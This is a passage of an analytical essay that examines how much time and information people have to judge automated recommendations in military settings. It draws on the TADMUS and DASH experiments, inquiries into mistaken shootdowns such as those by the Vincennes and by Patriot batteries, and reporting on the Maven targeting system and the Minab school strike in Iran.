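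DSS-2 was still a prototype in September 1998, when the Navy planned to test it aboard a ship the following year. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, set out a final laboratory experiment in June 1999. Eight six-person teams would use the standard equipment, and eight others would use the new display and receive several hours of training in decision-making and teamwork. Five more teams had used the display without the training in 1998, while the researchers were refining the procedure, and were to be compared with the other two groups to see how the display itself affected teamwork. The TADMUS evidence therefore concerns a promising prototype in a simulator, and doesn't establish how well crews would perform with it after months at sea.

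### DASH and the speed of planning

The US Air Force has recently tested software that does much more of the work. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas that began in April 2025. Companies and a military team develop planning tools with the officers who would use them. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* reports the Air Force's announcement that machine support could dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality. The Air Force later said that this support made decisions seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made alone.

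The second experiment, DASH 2, took place that summer. Seven teams had two weeks to write software that matched weapons and aircraft to a given set of targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software produced 10 courses of action in about eight seconds, while staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) turned these figures into the widely repeated claim that AI is 400 times faster, which compares about 0.8 seconds per plan for the software with about 320 seconds for the staff.

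The 400 is thus a ratio of plans per second, and counts every plan whether or not anyone needs it. The wait for a set of plans fell by a factor of 120. Neither number includes the time spent checking the plans. If an officer examines all ten, the whole process takes longer than 16 minutes once each check exceeds about 95 seconds. The staff's own three plans would also need checking, but the people who wrote them already know the reasons behind them.

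The software's plans had to be checked because, according to Claude, not all of them were viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. A tired officer could easily miss this, since the weapon, target and aircraft all look reasonable until someone considers the weather. Claude blamed the short development time and expected later versions to take such factors into account.

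The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more favorable and describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. It adds that in one case, a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. These statements are compatible with Claude's if the staff's plans also contained mistakes. The account also reports that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need nearly 17 hours. In practice, software would have to choose which solutions the officer sees, and that selection would need testing too.

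#### Better plans than the staff's

In DASH 3, held in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain faced harder problems. They had to plan airstrikes, move aircraft from a damaged base, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a drifting Navy vessel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's courses of action met the same standard.

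These results are impressive, but the conditions favoured the software. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the work, explained that the organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. To avoid using secret data, the organisers gave everyone about 20 pages of unfamiliar, unclassified substitutes, which people often forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company behind the best system had prepared the same material for its software by hand, reworking every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance.

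The 97% is also the figure for the best of several tools, whereas the 48% describes people's plans in general. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. DASH 3 may therefore have been a weak test of whether the software had stopped choosing infrared weapons for cloudy days.

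Even so, real wars also bring unfamiliar problems, missing expertise and too many documents. The experiment is good evidence for giving a planning staff software that retains everything in its briefing. It is weaker evidence for relying on the same staff to find the software's mistakes, because someone who can't write a sound electronic warfare plan may not recognise an unsound one. Judging a plan is often easier than writing one, but that has to be measured before anyone can assume it.

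#### Whether DASH measured judgement

DASH 2 compared people working alone with people assisted by software, and specialists from the Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on performance, workload and teamwork. The published figures cover the speed, number and validity of plans, but not how many of the software's invalid plans the operators rejected, or how many valid ones.

The published evidence about people's judgement consists mainly of comments. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began DASH 3 as a sceptic, described some of the software's outputs as "about 80% solutions" and said this had increased her trust. Her reaction was sensible if she could identify the missing 20%, but increased trust does not by itself show that she could, since people also come to trust systems whose mistakes they do not notice.

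#### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026, the Air Force combined tools from the first three experiments. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, another ranked the means of doing it, and a third added the supporting forces. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes airmen and members of the Space Force looking for faults in the software's reasoning while its developers sat behind them and made changes. The organisers reported a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of courses of action in the second week, but gave no numbers.

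Captain Adam Sochia said the team could now finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. A week's practice probably explains some of the gain. If the account is typical, the team now spends about ten minutes on each task. That may be enough if they used to spend the other 40 or 50 minutes looking up ranges and fuel loads, but not if they spent that time asking whether the plan made sense.

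The May experiment also gave operators the same interface whichever company's software was running behind it, so they did not have to learn several systems. But if one company's tool is right 97% of the time and another's 70%, operators need to know which one they are using, or they will trust the weaker tool too much and the stronger one too little. A small label and a record of each tool's past errors would solve much of this problem.

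In another round in July 2026, evaluators measured operators with and without the software and showed them timing and other process data as they worked. The scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement partway through. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part, as saying that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's "cognitive resources". The article reports no figures for workload or accuracy. Ohlund said that future experiments would present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would bring DASH closer to the situations TADMUS studied.

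### One commander and a hundred robots

The Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) looked more directly at workload. Its trials sent large groups of small aerial drones and ground robots into mock towns at Army training sites. In the system built by a team called CCAST, one swarm commander wore a virtual reality headset, saw the vehicles on a three-dimensional map, and ordered tactics such as surrounding a building. Software chose the vehicles and planned their routes. The approach resembles the Playbook system and avoids the usual limits on fan-out because the commander directs groups instead of individual vehicles.

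In 2023, Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker published data on this commander from the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in November 2021. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload from five components, including mental effort and speech. The estimates frequently exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander completed the missions, often in difficult conditions. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots of different types on realistic missions.

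The trial is strong evidence that 100 vehicles don't need 100 operators, because it used real machines that ran out of battery, lost contact and flew in wind. It is weaker evidence about human control over force. The commander belonged to the team that had built the system and knew it far better than a newly trained soldier would. The robots carried no live weapons, and printed tags marked many of the objects they had to find, so nobody had to tell a rocket launcher from a drilling rig. A commander already close to overload while moving vehicles would have little attention left for such decisions, so someone else may have to judge the targets if OFFSET-style control is to include attacks.

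### What the trials measured

| Trial | Speed | Quality of plans or actions | Workload | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TADMUS display | Critical contacts named earlier; defence more timely | Actions scored against the rules of engagement | Fewer exchanges of sensor data; officers' ratings | Choice of critical contacts compared with experts'; no count of wrongful engagements |
| DASH 2 | 10 plans in 8 s, against 3 in 16 min | On par with staff, by the official account | Data collected, no figures reported | No figures for flawed plans caught |
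| DASH 3 | Under 1 min, against about 19 min | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people | No figures reported | Comments about trust |
| May 2026 experiment | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one captain's account | Said to improve in the second week | No figures reported | Operators looked for faults; no count reported |
| OFFSET, final exercise | Not the main question | Missions completed | Often above the overload threshold | Not tested |

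TADMUS comes closest to measuring human judgement, because it asked officers what mattered and compared their answers with experts' answers. But it tested how they judged the situation, not how they judged the software's mistakes. DASH has many more of these mistakes and could study how operators judge them with little extra work. Its evaluators already decide which plans are valid, so they would only need to record which ones the operators accept or reject and how long they spend on each. They could also put the infrared weapon and the cloudy sky back into a few otherwise sensible plans, and count how many crews notice when they have ten minutes for a task instead of an hour.

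## Investigations of mistaken shootdowns in air defence

Inquiries into real engagements cover crews who believed that a missile was about to hit them. The organisers of DASH can't create that belief, though they could count how many flawed plans operators catch. Investigators can also sometimes compare what the equipment recorded with what people said and did, almost second by second.

### USS Stark, 1987: a crew that did not fire

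On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* reconstructs the timeline. The crew learned of the aircraft at about eight o'clock, when it was about 200 nautical miles away, and the ship's radar detected it at 8.58, at 70 miles. At 9.02, the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, heard that it would pass within four miles. The fighter's radar then locked on to the ship for several seconds. A minute later, an operator asked permission to send the standard radio warning, and Moncrief answered, "No, wait." The fighter turned towards the ship at 9.05 and fired its first missile at 9.07. The missile hit at 9.09.

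According to the Navy's inquiry under Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, which the Department of the Navy (2018) later released, the crew tracked the fighter constantly as it changed course and speed. But Moncrief noticed the decisive turn only after two minutes. The main operator of the electronic warfare console had switched off the audible alarm for incoming missiles. He said later that it went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals.

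The crew were collecting data for a routine report on the aircraft and believed, with some reason, that it would fly past. Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them an American warship. Command and staffing problems made matters worse. The weapons control post was empty, and another technician had left on personal business. The captain was in his cabin, and his deputy stood near Moncrief for about five minutes without asking what was happening.

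Less than five minutes passed between the fighter's turn and the first hit, but the Stark's crew could have used the hour before the turn to prepare. Three days earlier, the crew of the destroyer USS Coontz had asked an approaching Iraqi fighter to identify itself when it was 39 miles away. While they waited for an answer, they turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. All these steps were quick and reversible. The pilot never turned towards the Coontz, but he may never have intended to, so the incident doesn't prove that a warning would have saved the Stark.

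The *Los Angeles Times* article *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported Sharp's conclusion that the ship's equipment, "if properly employed", could have defended it without taking the first hit. The Navy reprimanded the captain and Moncrief, and both left the service. The Navy also gave commanders in the Gulf revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to wait to be fired on first.

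### USS Vincennes, 1988

Fourteen months later, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the seven minutes and eight seconds between detection and impact.

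| Minutes after detection (approx.) | Distance, nautical miles | Recorded altitude, feet | In the control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | Taking off | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 2 | 40 | 4,000 | Radio warnings begin |
| 3 | 34 | 6,200 | An operator reports a military transponder code, and the label becomes "F-14" |
| 4 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship reports that it intends to fire at 20 miles; one officer says it may be an airliner |
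| 5 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 6 | 16 | 11,200 | Reports that the aircraft is descending follow shortly |
| 7 | 10 | 12,950 | The crew launch two missiles |

The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense report that Rogers had to act before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles. Under the review-time formula, a crew would have six or seven minutes before the aircraft reached that point, so nearly half of the time had passed before the information reached Rogers. He spent much of the rest fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn to aim the other threw books and loose equipment to the floor.

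#### A label and a missing number

Captain Rogers and his main advisers sat in front of four large screens, each about a metre square. The screens could show an aircraft's identity, position, course and speed, but not its current altitude. Altitude appeared only on small text displays on the consoles, which Rogers routinely left to operators better trained to read them. The large screen in front of his air-warfare adviser showed the airway as a single line, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. The airliner was three to four miles from the centre, which Rogers considered suspicious.

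The "F-14" label probably came from another aircraft. An operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and used a separate device to read its transponder, the radio that identifies an aircraft. The device did not follow the airliner, and for almost 90 seconds it kept picking up signals from the original distance, where a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The ship's main computer, which matched each reply to a particular aircraft, recorded only a civilian code from the airliner.

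After another sailor typed "F-14" on the large screen, nobody could see that the label was based on one brief reading. The adviser might have asked for a second reading if the screen had shown the source and age of the identification, as in the redesigned approval screen for the truck. Crowe doubted that this would have changed much, because an attacker could also send a civilian code or no code at all.

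#### People who overruled the computer

In the last minute, the officer who coordinated the air picture repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Investigators suggested that he had become convinced an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously fitted the data to that belief. They also thought he might have confused altitude with distance, which was decreasing. The air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the report without looking. He later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable.

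This was nearly the opposite of automation bias. The investigators wrote that if the captain had relied only on his computer system's data, he might not have fired. Their superiors disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crowe doubted that one piece of information would have been decisive, while General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

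Others interpreted the same aircraft correctly. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, an operator judged it to be a civilian flight, and the captain decided it was no threat to his ship. On the Vincennes, an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers acknowledged him by raising a hand.

Rogers gained about another minute and a half by holding fire at 20 miles. He received more information in that time, but it included the false reports of a descent, which were worse than what he already had.

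The investigators recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and a transponder reader that automatically follows the selected aircraft. Crowe added that the display should separate crucial information from the rest, so that commanders did not have to look back and forth. The investigators also wanted missile exercises to include drones that fly like airliners, so that crews would face harmless aircraft among the threats. They recommended no disciplinary action. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser for failing to check the information he passed on, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn.

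The inquiry lists the attack on the Stark among the reasons for Rogers's decision. The Navy had responded to excessive caution by telling captains to defend themselves sooner, but it had not made airliners easier to recognise. This doesn't prove that the new rules caused the shootdown, but it shows why an inquiry into one kind of error should also consider how its remedies affect the opposite kind.

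### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The crew of the Vincennes had to identify the aircraft themselves because, as Crowe noted, the ship's combat system, Aegis, was never meant to recognise aircraft types. Identification was more automated by 2003 in Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system against aircraft and missiles. Its software classified what the radar detected and showed the crew the result.

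#### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. On a Patriot crew's screen, the symbol for the aircraft was that of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and it appeared to be flying straight at them. The crew queried its transponder, got no answer and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

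Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a figure of less than ten seconds for this incident, but the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the operators "about one minute" to decide whether to engage. The British figure is more reliable because the board of inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The operators therefore had about twelve times the five-second minimum the group proposes, and still fired on a friendly aircraft.

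The crew could not have found much contrary evidence in that minute. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture. They had not loaded the codes for one of the two transponder modes that might have identified the Tornado. The other mode depended on equipment in the aircraft that had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit.

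The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered many such weapons from around the world. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. Choosing them was a decision for people to make before the war, when they had far more than a minute, and no operator could correct it from the symbol on the screen.

The board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their drills had not concentrated on false alarms. Delay would also have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile. The crew needed to know that the classification was provisional and how long they could safely wait for another one. The TADMUS response manager gave similar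 information by showing the last useful moment for each action.

The board made 12 recommendations, including closer coordination between the people who plan flights and those who run operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every crew should test its transponder with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should cover every kind of failure. By May 2004, the ministry was making these changes.

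#### The American F/A-18

Eleven days after the Tornado, on 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre describes the incident in his 2018 book *Army of None*. After the first accident, crews had kept their launchers on standby to prevent unwanted firing. This time the screen showed a false ballistic missile track, and a battalion officer ordered the battery to bring its launchers to ready. The officer meant this as preparation, but the system was in automatic mode, and making the launchers ready allowed it to fire.

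In the first shootdown, that of the Tornado, management by consent failed because the crew approved an attack on the basis of a wrong label. In the second, management by exception failed because people thought they still had a decision to make when they had just removed the last obstacle to firing. A screen displaying "Launchers ready: system will fire without further approval" would have addressed the second problem but not the first.

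The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. Its public summary gives no timeline for the F/A-18 comparable to the British one. The board found three main shortcomings. The transponder system for identifying friendly aircraft worked poorly, as earlier exercises had shown. Batteries lacked a shared picture of the airspace. Patriot's largely automatic way of operating also suited heavy missile attacks better than skies crowded with friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training.

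John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, studied the operators' role for the Army. He argued that automation had turned operators into supervisors of a mostly idle system without preparing them for it. Their training consisted largely of rote drills, which taught them to carry out an engagement correctly but not to recognise one that made no sense. A veto button does little to help such crews, because they need to understand how the software classifies targets and where it tends to fail.

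### USS Gettysburg and the losses over Kuwait

In December 2024, the crew of USS Gettysburg, a cruiser with a later version of the Aegis system, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. They had mistaken it for an incoming missile, according to The Washington Times (2025). The jet was one of a group returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman from a raid on the Houthis in Yemen. The crew also fired at a second jet, narrowly missing it, and nobody died.

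Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation to describe a five-minute sequence of errors. The Navy has a codeword, "Bittersweet", for a possible attack on friendly forces, but commanders recognised the danger too late to use it. The article also describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the carrier group had been in the Red Sea for seven days, and the Houthis had answered its first raid with drones and anti-ship missiles earlier than the crew expected. That attack made another seem likely just as the jets were returning.

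In its summary, reproduced by Seawaves, the Navy gives three causes: too few chances for the cruiser and the carrier group to train together, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that subordinates repeatedly challenge a decision they think is wrong. On the Vincennes, an officer had raised the right possibility once and got a wave of the hand in response. The summary doesn't mention the display, so it can't show whether a better one would have helped. The most useful contrary evidence was that the group's own aircraft were returning, which other people in the group knew. When the Navy published the findings in December 2025, its vice chief said they reinforced the need to keep investing in people, Janes reported.

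In March 2026, early in the war with Iran, Kuwaiti fire destroyed three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) cites Congressional Research Service figures for the losses. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, Associated Press, 2026) attributes them to Kuwaiti air defences, which could mean a Patriot battery, another ground-based weapon or a fighter on patrol. As of early December 2026, public sources did not establish what had fired, how long the operators had, or what their screens showed, so it would be premature to count the losses as another Patriot failure or as evidence about automation.

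The same caution applies to an American F-16 that another US aircraft brought down on 4 December 2026. Two days later, Toropin reports, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting".

### Automatic modes on Patriot and Aegis

Both systems can operate with different amounts of human approval. A Patriot crew can choose management by consent or, against certain threats, management by exception. According to Scharre, Aegis crews write rules in advance that specify which tracks the system may attack and whether a person must approve. In the most automatic setting, the ship can fire at anything that meets the rules without further approval, and the captain can block all firing with a physical key.

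Hawley and Scharre both emphasise how differently the two services prepared their crews. In Scharre's account, Aegis officers put much effort into deciding which automatic rules suit each mission, and regard the system's actions as the captain's own. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust settings that others had chosen. The Aegis approach fits the earlier idea of a captain who decides in harbour what the ship's defences may do, because the person supervising the system also knows its limits.

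The Vincennes and the Gettysburg are reasons not to idealise Aegis practice. On the Vincennes, the missile supervisor asked for spoken confirmation of the order and pressed a button to authorise firing, and the captain turned a key. These steps ensured that somebody had deliberately approved the launch, but none required anyone to check whether the aircraft was an F-14. Aegis practice protects better against accidental launches like the one that killed White than against deliberate attacks on misidentified targets.

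### Whether more time would have helped

| Incident | Time for the decision | Where the contrary evidence was | Likely effect of another minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | Under 5 min from the fighter's turn to the hit | On the crew's own radar and warning equipment | Little, unless someone had noticed the turn |
| Vincennes | 3 min 40 s for the captain | On small displays in the room, and aboard USS Sides | Uncertain, because the spoken reports were getting worse |
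| Tornado | About 1 min | Mostly with other units | Probably enough for the software to reclassify the aircraft |
| F/A-18, 2003 | No public figure in the Defense Science Board's summary | In the wider air picture | Little, unless someone had realised that the system would fire |
| Gettysburg | About 5 min for the whole sequence | Elsewhere in the carrier group | Depends on whether anyone would have passed it on |

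Lack of time contributed to most of these mistakes, but it was usually not the only cause. In the Stark and Vincennes cases, the evidence was in the room, but the people who needed it were attending to other things. A better display or a different division of labour could have saved them time. In the Tornado case, most of the evidence was outside the Patriot crew's vehicle. No rearrangement of the screen could have supplied it, so a working data link would have helped more than a clearer symbol.

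Experts on the same watch also pass their errors to one another. The air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes trusted the coordinator, and the captain trusted the adviser. An interface can help by making independent checks very easy. For instance, if it shows "climbing, 12,000 feet" beside the aircraft's symbol, a captain who hears "descending" can see the contradiction without asking anyone.

### What changed, and whether anyone tested it

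The TADMUS display showed changes in altitude, which the captain's officers had reported to him incorrectly. Its simulator trial is the best test of any remedy discussed here, although it lacks a count of wrongful engagements. The Navy could have measured mistaken identification directly by carrying out the inquiry's other proposals, such as drones that imitate airliners, with and without the new displays, and publishing the results.

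The quickest change, putting Patriot launchers on standby, had been in place for less than two weeks when the second shootdown happened. It reduced the danger of an immediate launch but added a mode that the people giving orders did not fully understand. Any safeguard that adds a mode needs a test in which one person gives an order and another carries it out, because the operator may understand the mode when the officer giving orders by radio does not.

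The longer-term changes to Patriot are harder to judge. The Army improved communications and software after 2003 and revised some training. In a 2017 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Hawley still worried that the Army relied on rote practice and gave operators too little time to become expert. Even if American Patriots had no other well-known mistaken shootdown for some years, that would not show that the changes worked, because few crews faced many missiles and friendly aircraft at the same time. The Gettysburg investigation is too recent for anyone to have measured the effect of its remedies in comparable fighting.

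### Hindsight and missing successes

Investigators choose these cases because they ended badly. In the month before the Vincennes shootdown, American ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges to approaching aircraft, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. The inquiry does not analyse how crews resolved the other encounters, which displays they used or how often someone was right to hesitate. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles in the 2003 war, nearly all with clear success, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A rule that would have prevented the Tornado shootdown might have let one of those missiles through, so judging it requires data from both mistaken and successful engagements.

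Knowing the outcome also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The fighter's turn towards the Stark stands out because missiles followed, but the crew had seen or heard of many Iraqi flights that ended without incident. Similarly, the remark "possible COMAIR" looks important because the aircraft was an airliner, but it would have seemed a distraction if the aircraft had been an F-14.

First-hand accounts can mislead. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts Crowe's first public statement, that the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor, with the finding that it was climbing inside the corridor. Several of the ship's crew remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The tapes show that the aircraft passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell into the sea.

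Investigators could recover from the tapes the data the ship's computers held on the airliner and which buttons many operators had pressed. They could not extract the data from the separate display system used by the captain, his air-warfare adviser and the tactical action officer, so it is unknown what those three had called up on their consoles during the seven minutes.

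## Targeting software in use in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

The tapes from the Vincennes let investigators compare the crew's memories with the data from the ship's computers. No armed force has released comparable records from the targeting software it uses now. Outsiders depend on officials, who usually want to show that the software works; a few named officers and advisers; and anonymous sources, whose motives and access are hard to judge. None of these sources has provided measurements of how long people spent reviewing targets across a whole campaign.

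### Maven as its users see it

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US armed forces, is the best documented of these systems. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to have software pick out objects in drone video. In a *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a House subcommittee that analysts at that time spent sixteen-hour days watching such video. He added that good image recognition was not enough, because analysts still had to switch between eight unconnected screens and pass on their results in PowerPoint slides.

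Maven's users now work mainly from a single map. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the map combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that yellow boxes on the screen mark possible targets, while blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike sites such as schools and hospitals.

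If the truck in the village appeared in a yellow box, an operator could look at the evidence and either dismiss the truck or put it forward as a target. The software would then suggest which unit was best placed to strike and draft a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munition. An officer with the necessary authority would approve or refuse. Stanley told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that staff can go from identifying a target to acting on it "all from one system".

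This makes Maven a decision-support system that uses management by consent. It also proposes the weapon and the plan, so it automates more than information handling. The coloured boxes depend on the underlying records, so a school gets a blue box only if a record connected to Maven identifies it as a school.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study by Emelia Probasco for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the source of the best-known figures on Maven's efficiency. It examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in a series of exercises. The corps' targeting cell of about 20 people matched the efficiency of the American cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. The corps had also set a goal of making 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target.

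The comparison measures how much targeting work a cell does for its size. It doesn't measure how many targets were correct, and it leaves out the engineers and outside analysts who supply the cell with data. It is still good evidence that combining data saves a lot of labour. Many of the 2,000 people were probably copying information from one system to another, which software can do without taking over anyone's judgement. The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour is more worrying. If 20 people split the decisions equally and worked on them alone, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

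Joey Temple, a targeting officer at the corps, told Manson that Maven raised the number of targets Temple could sign off on in an hour from 30 to as many as 80, cutting the time for each from two minutes to as little as 45 seconds. Manson also reported that the corps' people correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the software did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. These figures are nearly three years old, and the software has probably improved since. But they suggest that the corps was already approving targets faster while its people were still better than the software at recognising them.

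### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven from the start, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. According to White House figures cited by Klare, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The White House called them all legitimate military targets, but news organisations reported that some of the destroyed sites were civilian.

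Stanley told the House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours. He did not specify which steps took seconds. Software can match a weapon to a target in seconds, but a cruise missile takes far longer to arrive, so "days into seconds" can't describe a whole strike. He gave no review times or error rates, and did not mention the school that American missiles had apparently hit on the first day.

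The pace could rise further. War on the Rocks reports that Project Maven claims it can now support 5,000 targets in a day. At that rate, the 20 reviewers in the earlier calculation would have less than six minutes for each target.

American officials say that people remain in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, said in March that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can make better decisions faster than the enemy can react. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Representative Rob Wittman, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, was confident that there is a human in the loop, but that other leaders responsible for overseeing the armed forces did not know how the military was using AI against Iran. Wittman may well be right, but a human in the loop may still have only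 45 seconds to consider each target.

#### What Claude did

Accounts differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Klare writes that Maven has included Claude since late 2024, and that commanders can use the two together to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance, and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

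An anonymous source familiar with the Pentagon's use of Claude described a more limited role to The Independent, saying that Claude helps staff understand large numbers of intelligence reports and that people decide what to strike. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets.

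These accounts may be compatible. A model that ranks buildings doesn't decide to strike them, but it influences which ones people examine. Klare reports that by May 2026 the Pentagon had barred Anthropic from serving the US military because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and a neighbouring pharmacy in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children, and Middle East Eye gives at least 175. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to The New Arab's *US ignored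 intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The Airwars figure is the safest minimum because its researchers used dozens of sources to identify victims by name.

#### An old record and an unseen note

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. According to Air Force Times, Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026, the school had a website and was active on social media.

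The American target record still described the building as part of a naval facility. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report on the investigation, an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the US military uses to develop targets, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The images used for the target were seven years old.

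The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The problem is older than the present software, since some of the target data American forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

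Officers at Central Command used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to a *New York Times* report that Middle East Eye cites. They still had two opportunities to discover the mistake. The New Arab reports that three anonymous sources told CNN the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The sources said staff ignored the warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike.

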